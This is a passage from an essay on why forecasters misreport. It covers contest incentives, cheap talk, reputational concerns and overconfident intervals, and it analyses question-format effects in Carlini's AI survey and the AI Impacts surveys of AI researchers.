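Monroe and colleagues also prove that two contestants will report almost honestly if they are close in skill and unsure enough about each other's forecasts and the outcomes. Roughly, each must believe that her chance of winning is between 20% and 80%, whatever she reports, and no single event should matter much to the result. When the contest is nearly even, each small improvement in her score adds about the same amount to her chance of winning, so she does best by maximising her expected score. Under a proper scoring rule, she does that by reporting honestly. Fay, by contrast, is so likely to win that extra points hardly help her, while a run of surprises could make her lose the prize.

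The largest possible departure from honesty shrinks roughly with the fourth root of the number of events, so halving it takes about 16 times as many events. But if one contestant is even slightly better, a long enough contest will put her far ahead, and the result no longer applies. Organisers who want honest forecasts may therefore do better with a moderate number of events. They can also show less on the leaderboard, so that contestants don't know how far ahead or behind they are.

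### A lottery that rewards honesty

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest without a random element can always give people a strict reason to be honest. Once everyone else's reports and the outcomes are fixed, a forecaster either wins or loses, and a small change to her report often won't change the result. She then has no reason to prefer the number she believes to one close by.

Their solution is a lottery in which better forecasts buy better odds. With n forecasters and one event, each wins with probability

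1/n + (1/n) × (her score − the average score of the others),

where a score is 1 minus the squared gap between forecast and outcome. She can't affect the others' scores, so she maximises her chance of winning by maximising her own expected score. With several events, the organiser averages these probabilities. In the ten-event contest against Gus, Fay would have a 58% chance if she honestly said 90%, 56% if she said 70% and just over 50% if she said 51%.

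The drawback of securing honesty this way is that Fay, who is far better than Gus, still loses 42% of the time. In a field of 100, nobody's chance of winning could exceed 2%. A second version holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. Fay would then win about 69% of ten-event contests and 95% of hundred-event ones. But this version guarantees honesty only if forecasters treat the events as unrelated, and many AI milestones are related, since one advance in robotics could settle several questions at once.

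### When talk shrinks to two messages

A forecaster may also care about what her listener does with the forecast. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a speaker who has information, can say anything without penalty, and wants the listener to reach a somewhat different conclusion than it supports. They found that she reports only which of a few intervals her information falls in. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, corrected part of the proof but confirmed the theorem.

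In the standard example, the speaker knows a number t, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The listener wants his estimate to equal t, and the speaker wants it to equal t + b. Each one's loss is proportional to the square of the gap between the estimate and the value they want. Suppose t is a roboticist's credence in the robot dinner, and b is 0.1 because she hopes to attract funding. If the listener believed whatever number she gave, she would add ten percentage points. He knows this and would subtract them, so she would add more, and exact numbers would soon carry no information.

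Two broad messages can survive. Suppose she says "unlikely" when t is below a cut c and "likely" when it is above. The listener's best estimates are the midpoints of the two intervals, c/2 and (1 + c)/2. At the cut she must be indifferent between the messages, so the estimate she wants, c + b, has to lie halfway between those midpoints:

c + b = (1 + 2c)/4, which gives c = 1/2 − 2b.

With b = 0.1, the cut between "unlikely" and "likely" is 0.3. The listener estimates 0.15 when he hears "unlikely" and 0.65 when he hears "likely". A roboticist whose own estimate is exactly 0.3 wants him to estimate 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both. One whose estimate is 0.2 wants him to estimate 0.3, which is closer to 0.15, so she prefers to say "unlikely".

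A third message is impossible because the same condition, which *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) gives for any number of messages, makes each interval 4b wider than the one below it. Three intervals would need widths of w, w + 0.4 and w + 0.8, which add up to more than 1 however small w is. If b were 0.02, there could be five messages. If b were 0.25 or more, no message would tell the listener anything. For any b, there is also an equilibrium in which the listener ignores the speaker, who then has no reason to say anything useful.

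The speaker coarsens her forecast even though she knows her credence exactly. A listener who understands her motive isn't misled on average, but he can infer from "likely" only that her credence is between 30% and 100%. Both are worse off than if she could commit to giving the exact number. The listener's average squared error is about 0.031 instead of zero, and her own average loss is about 0.041 instead of 0.01, so she would make that commitment if anyone could check her number.

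In the experiments reported in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, speakers consistently revealed more than the theory predicts, although they revealed less as their interests diverged from the listeners'.

### Experts who want to look well informed

Some forecasters care what the listener thinks of them, but not what he decides. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, model an expert who receives some private evidence and makes a report. An evaluator later sees what happened and judges how good her information was. The expert usually isn't honest, even though she wants to look accurate.

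Suppose everyone gives the robot an 85% chance of failing, and the expert's evidence is right 75% of the time. Her evidence points to success, but when she combines it with the general view, she still gives failure a 65% chance. If the evaluator takes her at her word, she will look better informed when her report matches the outcome. Since failure is more likely, she says her evidence points to failure. The evaluator can foresee this, so he learns nothing from her report. With evidence this accurate, she would report it honestly only if the general view put the chance of failure between 25% and 75%.

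In their richer examples, too, experts do the reverse of what Gus does and lean towards the answer people already expect, because an extreme prediction looks like the product of bad information. But if an expert knows how able she is, and the evaluator expects her to state her overall belief, she exaggerates, because abler experts tend to hold more extreme beliefs.

In a second paper, *Professional advice* (2006), Ottaviani and Sørensen let the strength of the evidence vary and found that an expert can convey at most two messages, which give the direction of her evidence but not its strength. When there are only two possible outcomes, she can't convey even the direction if the general view gives either outcome a probability above two-thirds, however good her reputation. An expert of middling reputation can convey it only if the general view is within about 0.7 percentage points of 50%.

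That last figure suggests the exact results are too fragile to apply to real forecasters. The two-message limit also depends on the form of the evidence, and a small change to that form allows three messages. The broader claim, that concern for reputation makes reports less informative, is more robust. *Looking into Crystal Balls* tested this in a laboratory and found widespread misreporting, even where honesty could have been an equilibrium. An earlier version of the paper also reports that many people told the truth when it wasn't in their interest.

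### Blame for the wrong side of 50%

In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, the evaluator updates his opinion of the expert perfectly. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner describe a cruder audience in their book *Superforecasting* (2015). If a forecaster says 70% and the event doesn't happen, people tend to call her wrong because they check only which side of 50% she was on, even though she expected that result three times in ten. A forecaster who says there is "a fair chance" is safe, because she can later claim to have meant more or less than 50%, whichever fits the outcome.

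Such an audience rewards only some kinds of vagueness. A forecaster gains nothing by moving from 70% to 60%, because she is still on the same side of 50%. To benefit, she has to say 50%, use a phrase that could fit either outcome, or say nothing. Lowering her forecast by ten points makes sense only if people blame her more for a larger miss.

She also loses the credit for being right when she is vague. As with the penalties in the quiz experiments, her threshold for answering depends on how heavily blame weighs against credit. At a credence of 0.7, she does better to stay silent only if blame weighs more than about 2.3 times as much as credit. The figure is about 1.2 at a credence of 0.55 and 19 at 0.95. The temptation to stay silent is therefore strongest near 50%, and with an audience like this she would withhold forecasts of 55% and 60% at a much lower level of blame than forecasts of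 95%. But an elastic phrase is more attractive than silence, because it can also earn her credit if the event happens.

### Forums and surveys with no prize

The contest models don't fit the LessWrong threads about GPT-4. Nobody added up scores or named a winner, and people chose which claims to forecast, so nobody had a lead to protect. Reputation is a more plausible incentive, since forum users post under names that others recognise, and Ottaviani and Sørensen note that the expert's reward "may be intangible".

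The threads show some signs of the audience Tetlock and Gardner describe. The person who was 65% sure that GPT-4 would fail to reverse strings called the forecast a miss when GPT-4 succeeded, though forecasts made at 65% should be wrong about a third of the time. The person who made the limerick forecast could claim a win because the word "reliably" left room for judgement. But people may also be vague because they haven't worked out a number, and several users volunteered exact probabilities when they could have stayed silent. The commenter who predicted that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem within five years also doesn't seem to have been pulled towards the expected answer.

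A dislike of misreporting may explain some of this candour. In *Private Languages*, Bertomeu (2026) extends the speaker's problem by assuming that she dislikes departing from a private reference point, such as the output of her own model. Even a slight dislike can lead her to reveal almost everything she knows, but without it the broad intervals return. The listener still couldn't take her numbers literally, because she inflates them, and would have to work out by how much.

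In an anonymous survey, nobody can praise or blame a respondent for her answer, so neither reputational explanation applies unless she doubts the promise of anonymity. She may still want to influence what readers conclude, as Crawford and Sobel's speaker does. But if 1,000 people answer and the organisers publish the mean, someone who thinks the probability is 30% and answers 100% raises the mean by only 0.07 percentage points. A respondent who wanted to raise the mean would also exaggerate, so this motive wouldn't explain answers of 50%.

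Professional economic forecasters round even in anonymous surveys, so fear of blame can't be the only reason for round answers, though it may lead people to round more when they sign their forecasts. Researchers could measure this effect by randomly assigning AI experts to answer the same questions either anonymously or under their own names. If fear of blame matters, the named group should give more answers of exactly 50% and leave more questions blank.

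## A survey that asked readers for 90% intervals about AI

In November 2024 Nicholas Carlini, who researches machine learning security, ran an unpaid survey of his website's readers, *You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini, 2024). It had about 30 questions on AI in 2027 and 2030. Half were yes-or-no questions, which readers answered with a probability. For the rest, they gave a 90% interval for some quantity. Readers could skip any question and were anonymous unless they chose otherwise. Carlini offered to email them every January from 2026 to 2030 with their answers and how these were holding up.

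He chose this format because he thought people with confident opinions about AI usually stated them too vaguely to be wrong. Nobody can refute "AIs can never reason", but one game can refute "An AI system will never beat a human at Go". He also wanted people to see afterwards whether they had been confidently wrong or just guessing, which a single figure can't show. Someone who predicts that AI will prove 20 new theorems may mean 18 to 22, or anything from 0 to 500.

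### At most half could be right

Carlini (2025) analysed the answers the following February, before they could be graded. One question asked what share of the other participants the best off-the-shelf AI system would beat in a widely recognised programming contest. He found that at most half of the respondents could be right, whatever the answer turned out to be, even though anyone could have guaranteed being right by writing "0 to 100".

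An example shows how he could know this in advance. Suppose six people give the ranges 20–50, 30–60, 55–80, 70–90, 85–99 and 0–100. No number lies inside more than three of these ranges, so at least three people must be wrong. If all six are 90% sure, they should expect between five and six of the ranges to be right.

One such question doesn't prove that people are badly calibrated. With 15 range questions, a group could get only half its ranges right on one and still reach 90% overall by getting about 93% right on the other 14. But Carlini saw the same overconfidence throughout the survey, both in people who expected AI to take everyone's job and in people who expected it to come to nothing.

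Some of the narrowest ranges were for the value of the leading AI companies. A few people were 90% sure that the most valuable company would be worth between $300 billion and $500 billion, while someone else gave a range of $2 billion to $20 trillion. On this question at least, some values fell inside most people's ranges, and oddly the middle of those values was lower for 2030 than for 2027. People who gave low values often expected AI models to become a cheap commodity, or expected AI to have taken over by 2030, which would leave the companies worth nothing.

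Readers also seemed to expect models to stay expensive. Companies charge for language models by the token, which is a word or part of a word. DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model slightly behind leading American ones, already cost about $1 per million tokens, so Carlini thought anyone whose range left out $1 would probably be wrong. The typical answer on unemployment was around 3% for both years, which he read as a forecast of little change. But many people's ranges left out 4%, and he pointed out that unemployment of 10% or more, which some people expected, would be a huge event.

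Carlini thought people too often left out unlikely outcomes. A 90% interval normally leaves a 5% chance beyond each end, so it should include an outcome at the edge of the scale if that outcome has more than a 5% chance. On a question about self-driving cars, he had expected more people to include zero, because something bad might happen and lead governments to ban the cars. He thought this was unlikely but probably had more than a 5% chance.

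The form may have narrowed some ranges. Carlini capped one question at $3 trillion, and for 2030 a good number of people reached the cap and may have wanted to go higher.

### What has happened in programming contests since

Carlini said he might start grading the answers in 2026, but he doesn't appear to have published any grades. On the programming question, some readers had given an upper limit below 50%. Carlini suspected that OpenAI's o1 model had already passed that level in some contest when they answered. By February 2025, a later model, o3, ranked in the top 1% of people on CodeForces, a website that runs programming contests.

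At the 2025 finals of the ICPC, the top university programming contest, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). Carlini's question is about off-the-shelf systems in 2027, so a lab's own entry may not count. But if an off-the-shelf system beats everyone, the answer will be 100%, and even a range of 85 to 99 will miss by one point.

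### Why doubt doesn't widen a range

The same person can easily look modest when asked for a probability and overconfident when asked for a range. Suppose Hana doesn't follow programming contests. If a survey asks for the chance that AI will beat 80% of participants, she can say "fifty-fifty". If it asks for a range that she is 90% sure contains the percentage of participants AI will beat, the equivalent answer is 0 to 100, which looks like a refusal to answer. She is more likely to think of a plausible figure, such as 60%, and add a little on each side.

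Rounding hardly affects how wide her range is. If she has 52 to 71 in mind and rounds to 50 to 70, the width goes from 19 points to 20. But her range may still be far too narrow. Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, found that people's ranges were sometimes only 40% as wide as good calibration required. At that ratio, a 20-point range would need to be 50 points wide.

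Hana may also ignore the "90%". She states her own confidence when she answers a yes-or-no question, but in a range question the collector chooses it for her. Langnickel and Zeisberger (2016), in *Do we measure overconfidence?*, found that the confidence level they requested made no difference to how confident people felt. Teigen and Jørgensen (2005), in *When 90% confidence intervals are 50% certain*, found that people also gave ranges of much the same width whether they were asked for high or low confidence.

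If people give the same range whatever confidence level they are asked for, how well calibrated they look depends on the level requested. Ranges that contain the truth 70% of the time are too narrow for a 90% request, about right for 70% and too wide for 50%. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2020) reports that Budescu and Du found this pattern in 2007. Asking for 70% wouldn't reliably solve the problem, though, because in many other studies the ranges contained the truth much less often.

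### Two ends, or one range to judge

Soll and Klayman asked people for each end of the range separately. People gave one number that they thought the true value had a 90% chance of being above, and another that they thought it had a 90% chance of being below. This leaves 10% beyond each end, so the two numbers enclose an 80% range. Dorst and Mandelkern report in *The case for overconfidence is overstated* that the true value fell inside 57% of these ranges, compared with 39% of the 80% ranges people gave in one go. Soll and Klayman suggest that people search their knowledge twice when they think about the ends separately, and so find more reasons to go higher or lower.

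*Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* (Rinne and Mazzocco, 2013) describes a study in which Teigen and Jørgensen asked people for ranges they were supposed to be 90% sure of, for quantities such as the population of Spain. The same people then estimated how likely their ranges were to contain the true values. Their estimates could be 50% or lower, and the ranges contained the true values even less often than they estimated.

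Winman, Hansson and Juslin report in *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004) that, in another pair of experiments, overconfidence almost disappeared when people judged the probability that a given range contained the answer. They turned this into a method in which the collector proposes a range and the person judges its probability, without having to think of a range themselves. If the probability is below 90%, the next range is wider, and if it is above 90%, the next is narrower. Hana might give 50–70 a 45% chance, 40–80 a 70% chance and 25–95 a 90% chance, at which point the collector stops, with a range 70 points wide.

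The benefit didn't last when people went back to giving ordinary ranges. Apparently they had done well because of how the question was asked, and hadn't learned to give more accurate ranges.

### Spreading probability over every outcome

Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, went further and had people consider the whole scale. The experimenters divided it into bins, and participants gave each bin a probability so that the total was 100%. For the programming question, Hana might give these answers:

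| AI beats this share of participants | Hana's probability |
|---|---|
| 0–20% | 5% |
| 20–40% | 10% |
| 40–60% | 15% |
| 60–80% | 40% |
| 80–100% | 30% |

To get a 90% range, Haran and colleagues start with the likeliest bin and add neighbouring ones. The three bins from 40 to 100 hold 85%, so Hana needs another 5%, which is half of what she gave to 20–40. Adding the upper half of that bin gives a range of 30 to 100.

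In the first experiment, 103 people forecast the high temperature in Pittsburgh a month ahead. The ranges from the bins contained the actual temperature 88% of the time, about as often as they should have. Ordinary 90% ranges contained it only 74% of the time, as did ranges whose two ends were asked for separately, so the experiment didn't reproduce the improvement Soll and Klayman found. However, everyone answered in all three formats, in random order, so using one format may have affected their answers in the next.

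The second experiment used temperatures in Washington, DC, and gave different people different formats. The hit rates were 74% for the bins and 29% for ordinary ranges. The 29% represents only 7 of 24 people, and they could easily all be wrong together because they were forecasting the weather in one city at about the same time of year. The third experiment is more convincing because 334 people estimated the years in which 16 American presidents were first elected. The bins produced ranges that were right 77% of the time and averaged 36 years in width, while the ordinary ranges were right 54% of the time and averaged 18 years.

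People who had used the bins first gave wider ordinary ranges, averaging about 21 years instead of 16. Haran and colleagues took this as a sign that the method changes how people think. But the middles of the ranges were no closer to the truth.

Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, doubt that filling in bins makes people less sure. Someone who sees eight bins may feel she should put something in most of them, even if she thinks some of the outcomes are impossible. Her range then gets wider without her belief changing. To test this, they had people make a prediction, randomly assigned some to fill in bins, and measured everyone's confidence in the prediction in the same way.

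In ten experiments on sports results and other people's preferences, Hu and Simmons found that filling in the bins usually made people more confident and sometimes made no difference. They had expected it to make people less confident. They think distributing the probabilities reinforces what people already believe. They also failed to replicate the effect on later ranges.

Both sets of results can be right. Bins may still be a good choice for surveys that need ranges containing the answer, since hit rates did improve. But that improvement doesn't mean that respondents have become more doubtful or would act more cautiously.

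### Letting people choose their own confidence

Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, let experts state their own confidence level instead of assigning one. The experts gave the lowest realistic value, the highest realistic value and a best guess, then said how confident they were that the range contained the truth. Across three studies, in which 21, 24 and 34 experts predicted disease rates or numbers of marine invertebrates, 80% intervals contained the truth 68% of the time.

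That is a gap of 12 percentage points, with a margin of error from about 4 to 20. Two of the studies also included a three-step version in which the experts had to give a range at a set confidence level. The four-step version seemed to do better, but the difference was only just distinguishable from chance. Whether people give their best guess before or after the range probably doesn't matter much. Mandel and colleagues tested the two orders on different groups and found no difference in calibration.

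People who collect forecasts this way have to compare ranges with different confidence levels. Suppose an expert's best guess is 30 and she is 60% sure of 20 to 40. The simplest way to get an 80% range is to stretch hers by 80/60, which gives about 17 to 43. But if her beliefs follow a bell curve, that range has only a 74% chance of containing the true value, and an 80% range would be about 15 to 45. A careless conversion can therefore add overprecision that wasn't in the expert's answer.

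Here are the hit rates from the four sets of experiments:

| Experiment | Format | Confidence claimed | Ranges that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soll and Klayman | One range | 80% | 39% |
| | Two separate ends | 80% | 57% |
| Teigen and Jørgensen | One range | 90% | Below 50% in some cases |
| Haran and colleagues, Pittsburgh weather | One range | 90% | 74% |
| | Two separate ends | 90% | 74% |
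| | Bins | 90% | 88% |
| Washington weather | One range | 90% | 29% |
| | Bins | 90% | 74% |
| Presidents | One range | 90% | 54% |
| | Bins | 90% | 77% |
| Speirs-Bridge and colleagues | Four steps | 80% | 68% |

In experiments by the same team, ordinary 90% ranges contained the true answer anywhere from 29% to 74% of the time, so the subject matters at least as much as the format. No format can guarantee a particular hit rate on questions about AI. Jon Baron, quoted in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025), similarly thinks that overprecision is a psychological problem that no mathematical method will fix consistently, though some psychological techniques might help a lot.

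### Careless, helpful or too sure?

A narrow range can have causes other than false certainty. Hana may have rushed through the survey, or she may have wanted to say something useful, as people often do when they choose between vague and precise answers. Dorst and Mandelkern argue for the second explanation. They simulated people with perfectly calibrated beliefs who gave up some accuracy to be more informative, and these people's ranges looked extremely overconfident.

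Dorst and Mandelkern's account explains why the format of the question matters. When people are asked "What range is it in?", a narrower range seems a better answer because it rules out more possibilities. But "60%" is just as informative as "90%" when the question is "How likely is it to be in this range?", so people have no reason to exaggerate. Dorst and Mandelkern cite a study in which people gave ten 90% ranges and then, on average, expected only six to be right.

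A reader of Dorst and Mandelkern's essay objected that people may give informative answers in everyday life, but a researcher who asks for a 90% range wants something else. Dorst and Mandelkern accept that people misunderstand the question, but think the habit behind the mistake is sensible. They say people would have to make their ranges between 5 and 17 times as wide to be right 90% of the time, like a dinner guest who promises to arrive between five and eight.

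Paying people for good ranges is one way to find out how much of the narrowness they can correct, but the payment has to be designed carefully. If people earn money whenever their range contains the answer, they will make it extremely wide. If they earn money for getting exactly nine out of ten right, they can give nine extremely wide ranges and one that is sure to miss.

A better rule sets the penalty at the width of the range plus 20 times the distance by which the true value falls outside it. If Hana raises her upper limit by one point, the extra width adds one point to her penalty, but she avoids 20 points if the true value is higher still. Raising the limit therefore lowers her expected penalty as long as she thinks the chance of a higher value is more than 1 in 20. The same is true at the lower end, so her best range leaves out 5% on each side and is an honest 90% interval. Krawczyk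 (2011), in *Overconfident for real?*, paid people under a scheme of this general kind and found that they gave wider ranges. So people can correct at least some of the usual narrowness when they have a reason to.

Paying respondents could reduce both carelessness and the wish to be informative, so it can't show which one affected their ranges. Researchers could instead tell half of the respondents that readers will use the ranges to prepare for the worst. Those who had been trying to be informative should then widen their ranges, while careless respondents shouldn't change theirs much. Asking a few questions twice would also help, because careless respondents' ranges should vary more.

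If people really are too certain, they should be so even when nobody asks them for a range. *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment* describes a test in which people gave single estimates and the penalties for guessing too high and too low differed. If the penalty for each unit too high is three times the penalty for each unit too low, people should choose an estimate that they think has a 25% chance of being too high. The less sure they are, the more they should lower their estimate. People adjusted less than they should have, given how much they really knew. They had no reason to sound informative, so this is good evidence that some of the excess certainty is real, although people may also be bad at working out how far to adjust.

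Hu and Simmons give a reason not to infer too much from the width of a range alone. In one of their experiments, football fans could take 20 cents or bet on their prediction for a chance at 40 cents. Fans who said they were more confident were more likely to bet (a correlation of 0.28), but the width of fans' 90% ranges had almost no relation to whether they bet (−0.05).

All three explanations could apply to Carlini's readers. Those who put the programming result below 50% may have been out of date. Carlini suggests that someone who last tried a chatbot in early 2023 would have had good reason to think AI was bad at programming. Such a person is too sure because she doesn't realise how much has changed. The reader who gave $300 billion to $500 billion may also have been too sure, or may have given a best guess with a bit of room around it.

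One more question at the end of the survey would have helped to distinguish overconfidence from a wish to be informative: "How many of your ranges do you expect to be right?" A reader who gave 15 ranges and answered "nine" never believed they were 90% intervals, and whoever collected the forecasts could treat them as 60% intervals. If she answered "thirteen or fourteen" and only seven turned out to be right, a wish to be informative would not explain her misses well.

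## Asking AI researchers for a year or for a probability

Carlini gave all his readers the same form, so we can't tell how they would have answered a different one. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, avoids this problem in its surveys of AI researchers. It writes every question about timing in two forms, fixed-probability and fixed-year, and randomly assigns one form to each respondent.

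The surveys went to people who had recently published at leading AI venues, and 352 of them responded in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the last two surveys. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for a milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having arrived. The other half estimated the chance that it would arrive within a fixed number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. Each person got the same form throughout the survey, to avoid confusion, so the surveys can show that two similar groups disagree but not that any one person is inconsistent.

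AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods reports that in 2023, at least 90% of the people who saw each ordinary question answered it. Like Yudkowsky's question to his panel, asking for the year by which a milestone is 90% likely sets a high confidence threshold. But Yudkowsky also set the deadline, whereas these respondents could reach 90% by naming a later year. They also answered in private and were paid about $50.

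A similar survey in 2019 lost many more forecasts. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) received 524 responses but dropped 214 because they contained no answers to the forecasting questions, and another 12 because their probabilities didn't increase over time as they should. Some of the 214 people may not have had the chance to answer, since a technical error removed questions from part of the survey.

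### From three answers to a curve

Three answers don't show what a respondent thinks about the years in between, and years can't be averaged with probabilities. Grace and colleagues therefore fit a curve to each person's answers that gives a probability for every future year. They use the gamma curve, which starts at 0 and rises towards 1. It has two adjustable numbers, a shape k and a scale θ. The probability that the milestone has arrived within t years is

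F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫₀^(t/θ) x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx,

where Γ(k) is the constant that makes the curve level off at 1. A computer looks for the k and θ that make the curve pass as close as possible to the three answers, by minimising the sum of the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and the curve's.

Suppose Iris gives a milestone a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. The best-fitting gamma distribution has a shape of about 1.57 and a scale of about 15.75 years. It gives probabilities of 10%, 51% and 89% for those periods, close to her answers.

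Jon answers the fixed-year form and gives the same milestone a 0% chance within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. A gamma curve can also match these answers closely, but, as Zhang and colleagues point out, it assumes that the milestone will eventually arrive. The curve therefore keeps rising, and reaches 50% after about 150 years. Jon gave no probability for any date beyond 50 years, and may think there is a good chance that the milestone will never arrive.

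Grace and colleagues combine the forecasts by averaging everyone's probabilities for each year. At 50 years, Iris's curve is at 89% and Jon's is at 10%, which average to about 50%. The combined forecast therefore gives an even chance within about 50 years, although Iris gives an even chance within 20 years and Jon within 150.

Averaging the years directly would be much worse. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 answers and found that a few people gave enormous numbers. When respondents estimated how many years it would take to reach an even chance that machines could do every occupation, the median answer was 70 years and the mean about 784,000.

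Adamczewski also found that more than 15% of the gamma curves fitted very poorly. A curve with two adjustable numbers usually can't pass through three points, and the least-squares method often matched two of them but not the third. One respondent put the chance within 150 years at 90%, and the fitted curve gave more than 99.9%. These probabilities differ by only 0.1, but as odds they are 9 to 1 and about 7,000 to 1. Adamczewski recommends the logarithmic measure of error, which penalises mistakes near certainty more heavily, and a more flexible curve that passes through all three points.

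Neither change made much difference to the combined forecast, because most of the original curves fitted well enough. The method of combining them matters more. Zhang and colleagues took the median shape and the median scale of everyone's curves and drew a single curve from those two numbers. When they applied this method to the 2016 answers as well, the date for an even chance of machines outperforming people at everything moved from about 2061 to 2058. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) gave 2049 as the date for a bestselling book written by AI, but Zhang and colleagues give 2059 for the 2016 survey, apparently because of the different method.

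### Seventeen years or thirty-four

The most widely quoted forecast from these surveys is for "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". In 2023, AI Impacts' combined forecast gave this an even chance by 2047, 24 years away. People who named years put the even chance at 2040, 17 years away, while people who gave probabilities put it at 2057, 34 years away.

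The gap doesn't depend on the gamma curve. Adamczewski lists the answers before any fitting, and the medians for this milestone were as follows:

| Fixed-probability form | Median answer | Fixed-year form | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance | 5 years | Within 10 years | 10% |
| 50% chance | 20 years | Within 20 years | 30% |
| 90% chance | 50 years | Within 40 years | 50% |

Among people who named years, the median answer was 5 years for a 10% chance and 20 years for a 50% chance. Among people who gave probabilities, the median answer was 10% at 10 years and 50% at 40 years, exactly twice as long in both cases. All of these medians are round numbers, so the true ratio may be somewhat different.

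The other surveys found the same pattern. In 2016, the form of the question affected the answers to every question about timing, as it had in pilot studies. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues found that people who named years gave timelines 57% shorter than those who gave probabilities, after allowing for differences such as where respondents had studied. The effect also appears for narrower milestones. In the 2023 survey, the median respondent who gave probabilities thought there was an even chance that machines could do a retail salesperson's job by 2043. About 85% of those who named years put the even chance in 2043 or earlier.

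A gap this size matters when people compare surveys. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, which is less than the 17-year gap between the two question forms in 2023. Both surveys used both forms in the same way, so the form doesn't explain the shift. But if the 2022 survey had used only fixed-year questions and the 2023 survey only fixed-probability ones, the shift would have appeared much larger.

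The form of the question also affects how one reads the history of AI forecasting. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) asks whether the move to earlier dates reflects real progress or an old tendency to put AGI roughly 15 to 25 years away. The fixed-probability form gives 17 years, which is within that range, but the fixed-year form gives 34. The combined forecast in 2016 was 45 years, so AI researchers as a group haven't always put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away.

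AI Impacts has also published a 2024 survey, under the headline *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*.

### Why naming a year gives earlier dates

Respondents were randomly assigned one form of the question, so the surveys show that the form changes the answers. They don't show why, because the two forms differ in several ways at once and everyone who got fixed probabilities saw the same three. But the pattern of answers makes some explanations more plausible than others.

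A reluctance to give extreme probabilities can't explain the gap between 17 and 34 years. Someone who is 80% confident that a milestone will arrive within 40 years might say 65%, but she would also raise a credence of 20%, perhaps to 35%, and leave a credence of 50% unchanged. Her stated probabilities would rise more slowly over time but still reach 50% at the same date.

The other points on the curve don't fit this explanation either. Iris's answers were the median answers to the fixed-probability questions about high-level machine intelligence, so her curve can be compared with the median answers to the fixed-year questions:

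| Within | Iris's curve | Median fixed-year answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 24% | 10% |
| 20 years | 51% | 30% |
| 40 years | 82% | 50% |

If people who gave probabilities had the same beliefs as Iris but shaded them towards 50%, their answer for 10 years would be above 24%, but it was 10%. They gave lower probabilities at every date, including the earlier ones. Many were also willing to give extreme answers. More than a quarter said 100% when asked whether machines would be able to do a retail salesperson's job by 2073.

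Anchoring fits better, because it would push answers to the two forms of the question in opposite directions. People who anchor start from a number they have in mind and adjust it too little. A respondent asked for a year may start from today and move forward until an even chance seems right, so adjusting too little makes her date too early. A respondent asked for a probability may start from 0%, because the milestone hasn't happened yet, and raise the figure until it seems right. If she doesn't raise it enough, her curve reaches 50% too late.

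The years in the question may also act as anchors. A list that runs to 40 or 50 years could suggest that its writers think the milestone may take that long. A similar effect appeared in the exercise about the number of Muslims in England and Wales, where people who first considered a high figure gave higher probabilities to both figures. By analogy, a list of distant years could make people expect the milestone later and give every year a lower probability. The fixed-probability form mentions no years, so it can't have this effect.

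AI Impacts could test this by randomly giving some people a list of 5, 10 and 20 years and others a list of 20, 40 and 80. Both groups would give a probability for 20 years. If the second group gave lower probabilities, the list would be at least part of the cause.

The fixed-probability form also suggests that the milestone will arrive. Someone who thinks it probably never will can't truthfully give a year for 50%. She might name a huge number, as some people seem to have done, or ignore her doubt and say when she would expect the milestone if it did arrive. If many people ignored their doubts, the two forms should differ more at 50% than at 10%, because more people can truthfully give a year for 10%. The raw medians differ by a factor of two at both levels, so this probably isn't the main cause of the difference between the forms.

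People may also pay too little attention to the length of time in a fixed-year question, as Stael von Holstein and Matheson warned. That would explain the low probability for 40 years, but it would make the probability for 10 years too high. The median answer for 10 years was 10%, well below Iris's 24%.

None of this shows which form of question gives answers closer to what researchers believe. If anchoring is the cause, the fixed-probability dates are too early and the fixed-year dates too late, which would be a reason to average them. Grace and colleagues give the two forms equal weight, but only because they don't know which is more accurate. The laboratory experiment favours the fixed-year form, since answers were slightly more accurate when the value was fixed. But it is weak evidence about AI, because its participants weren't forecasting technology decades ahead.

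### All tasks or all occupations

The surveys contain an even larger gap between forecasts for two milestones that sound almost the same. Some respondents forecast high-level machine intelligence, which concerns every task. Others forecast the "full automation of labor", which arrives when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions are about what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

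| Survey | Even chance for all tasks | Even chance for all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

An occupation seems to be either a complicated task or a collection of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they should be able to do every occupation, or be close to it. So the date for occupations should be about the same as the date for tasks, or earlier.

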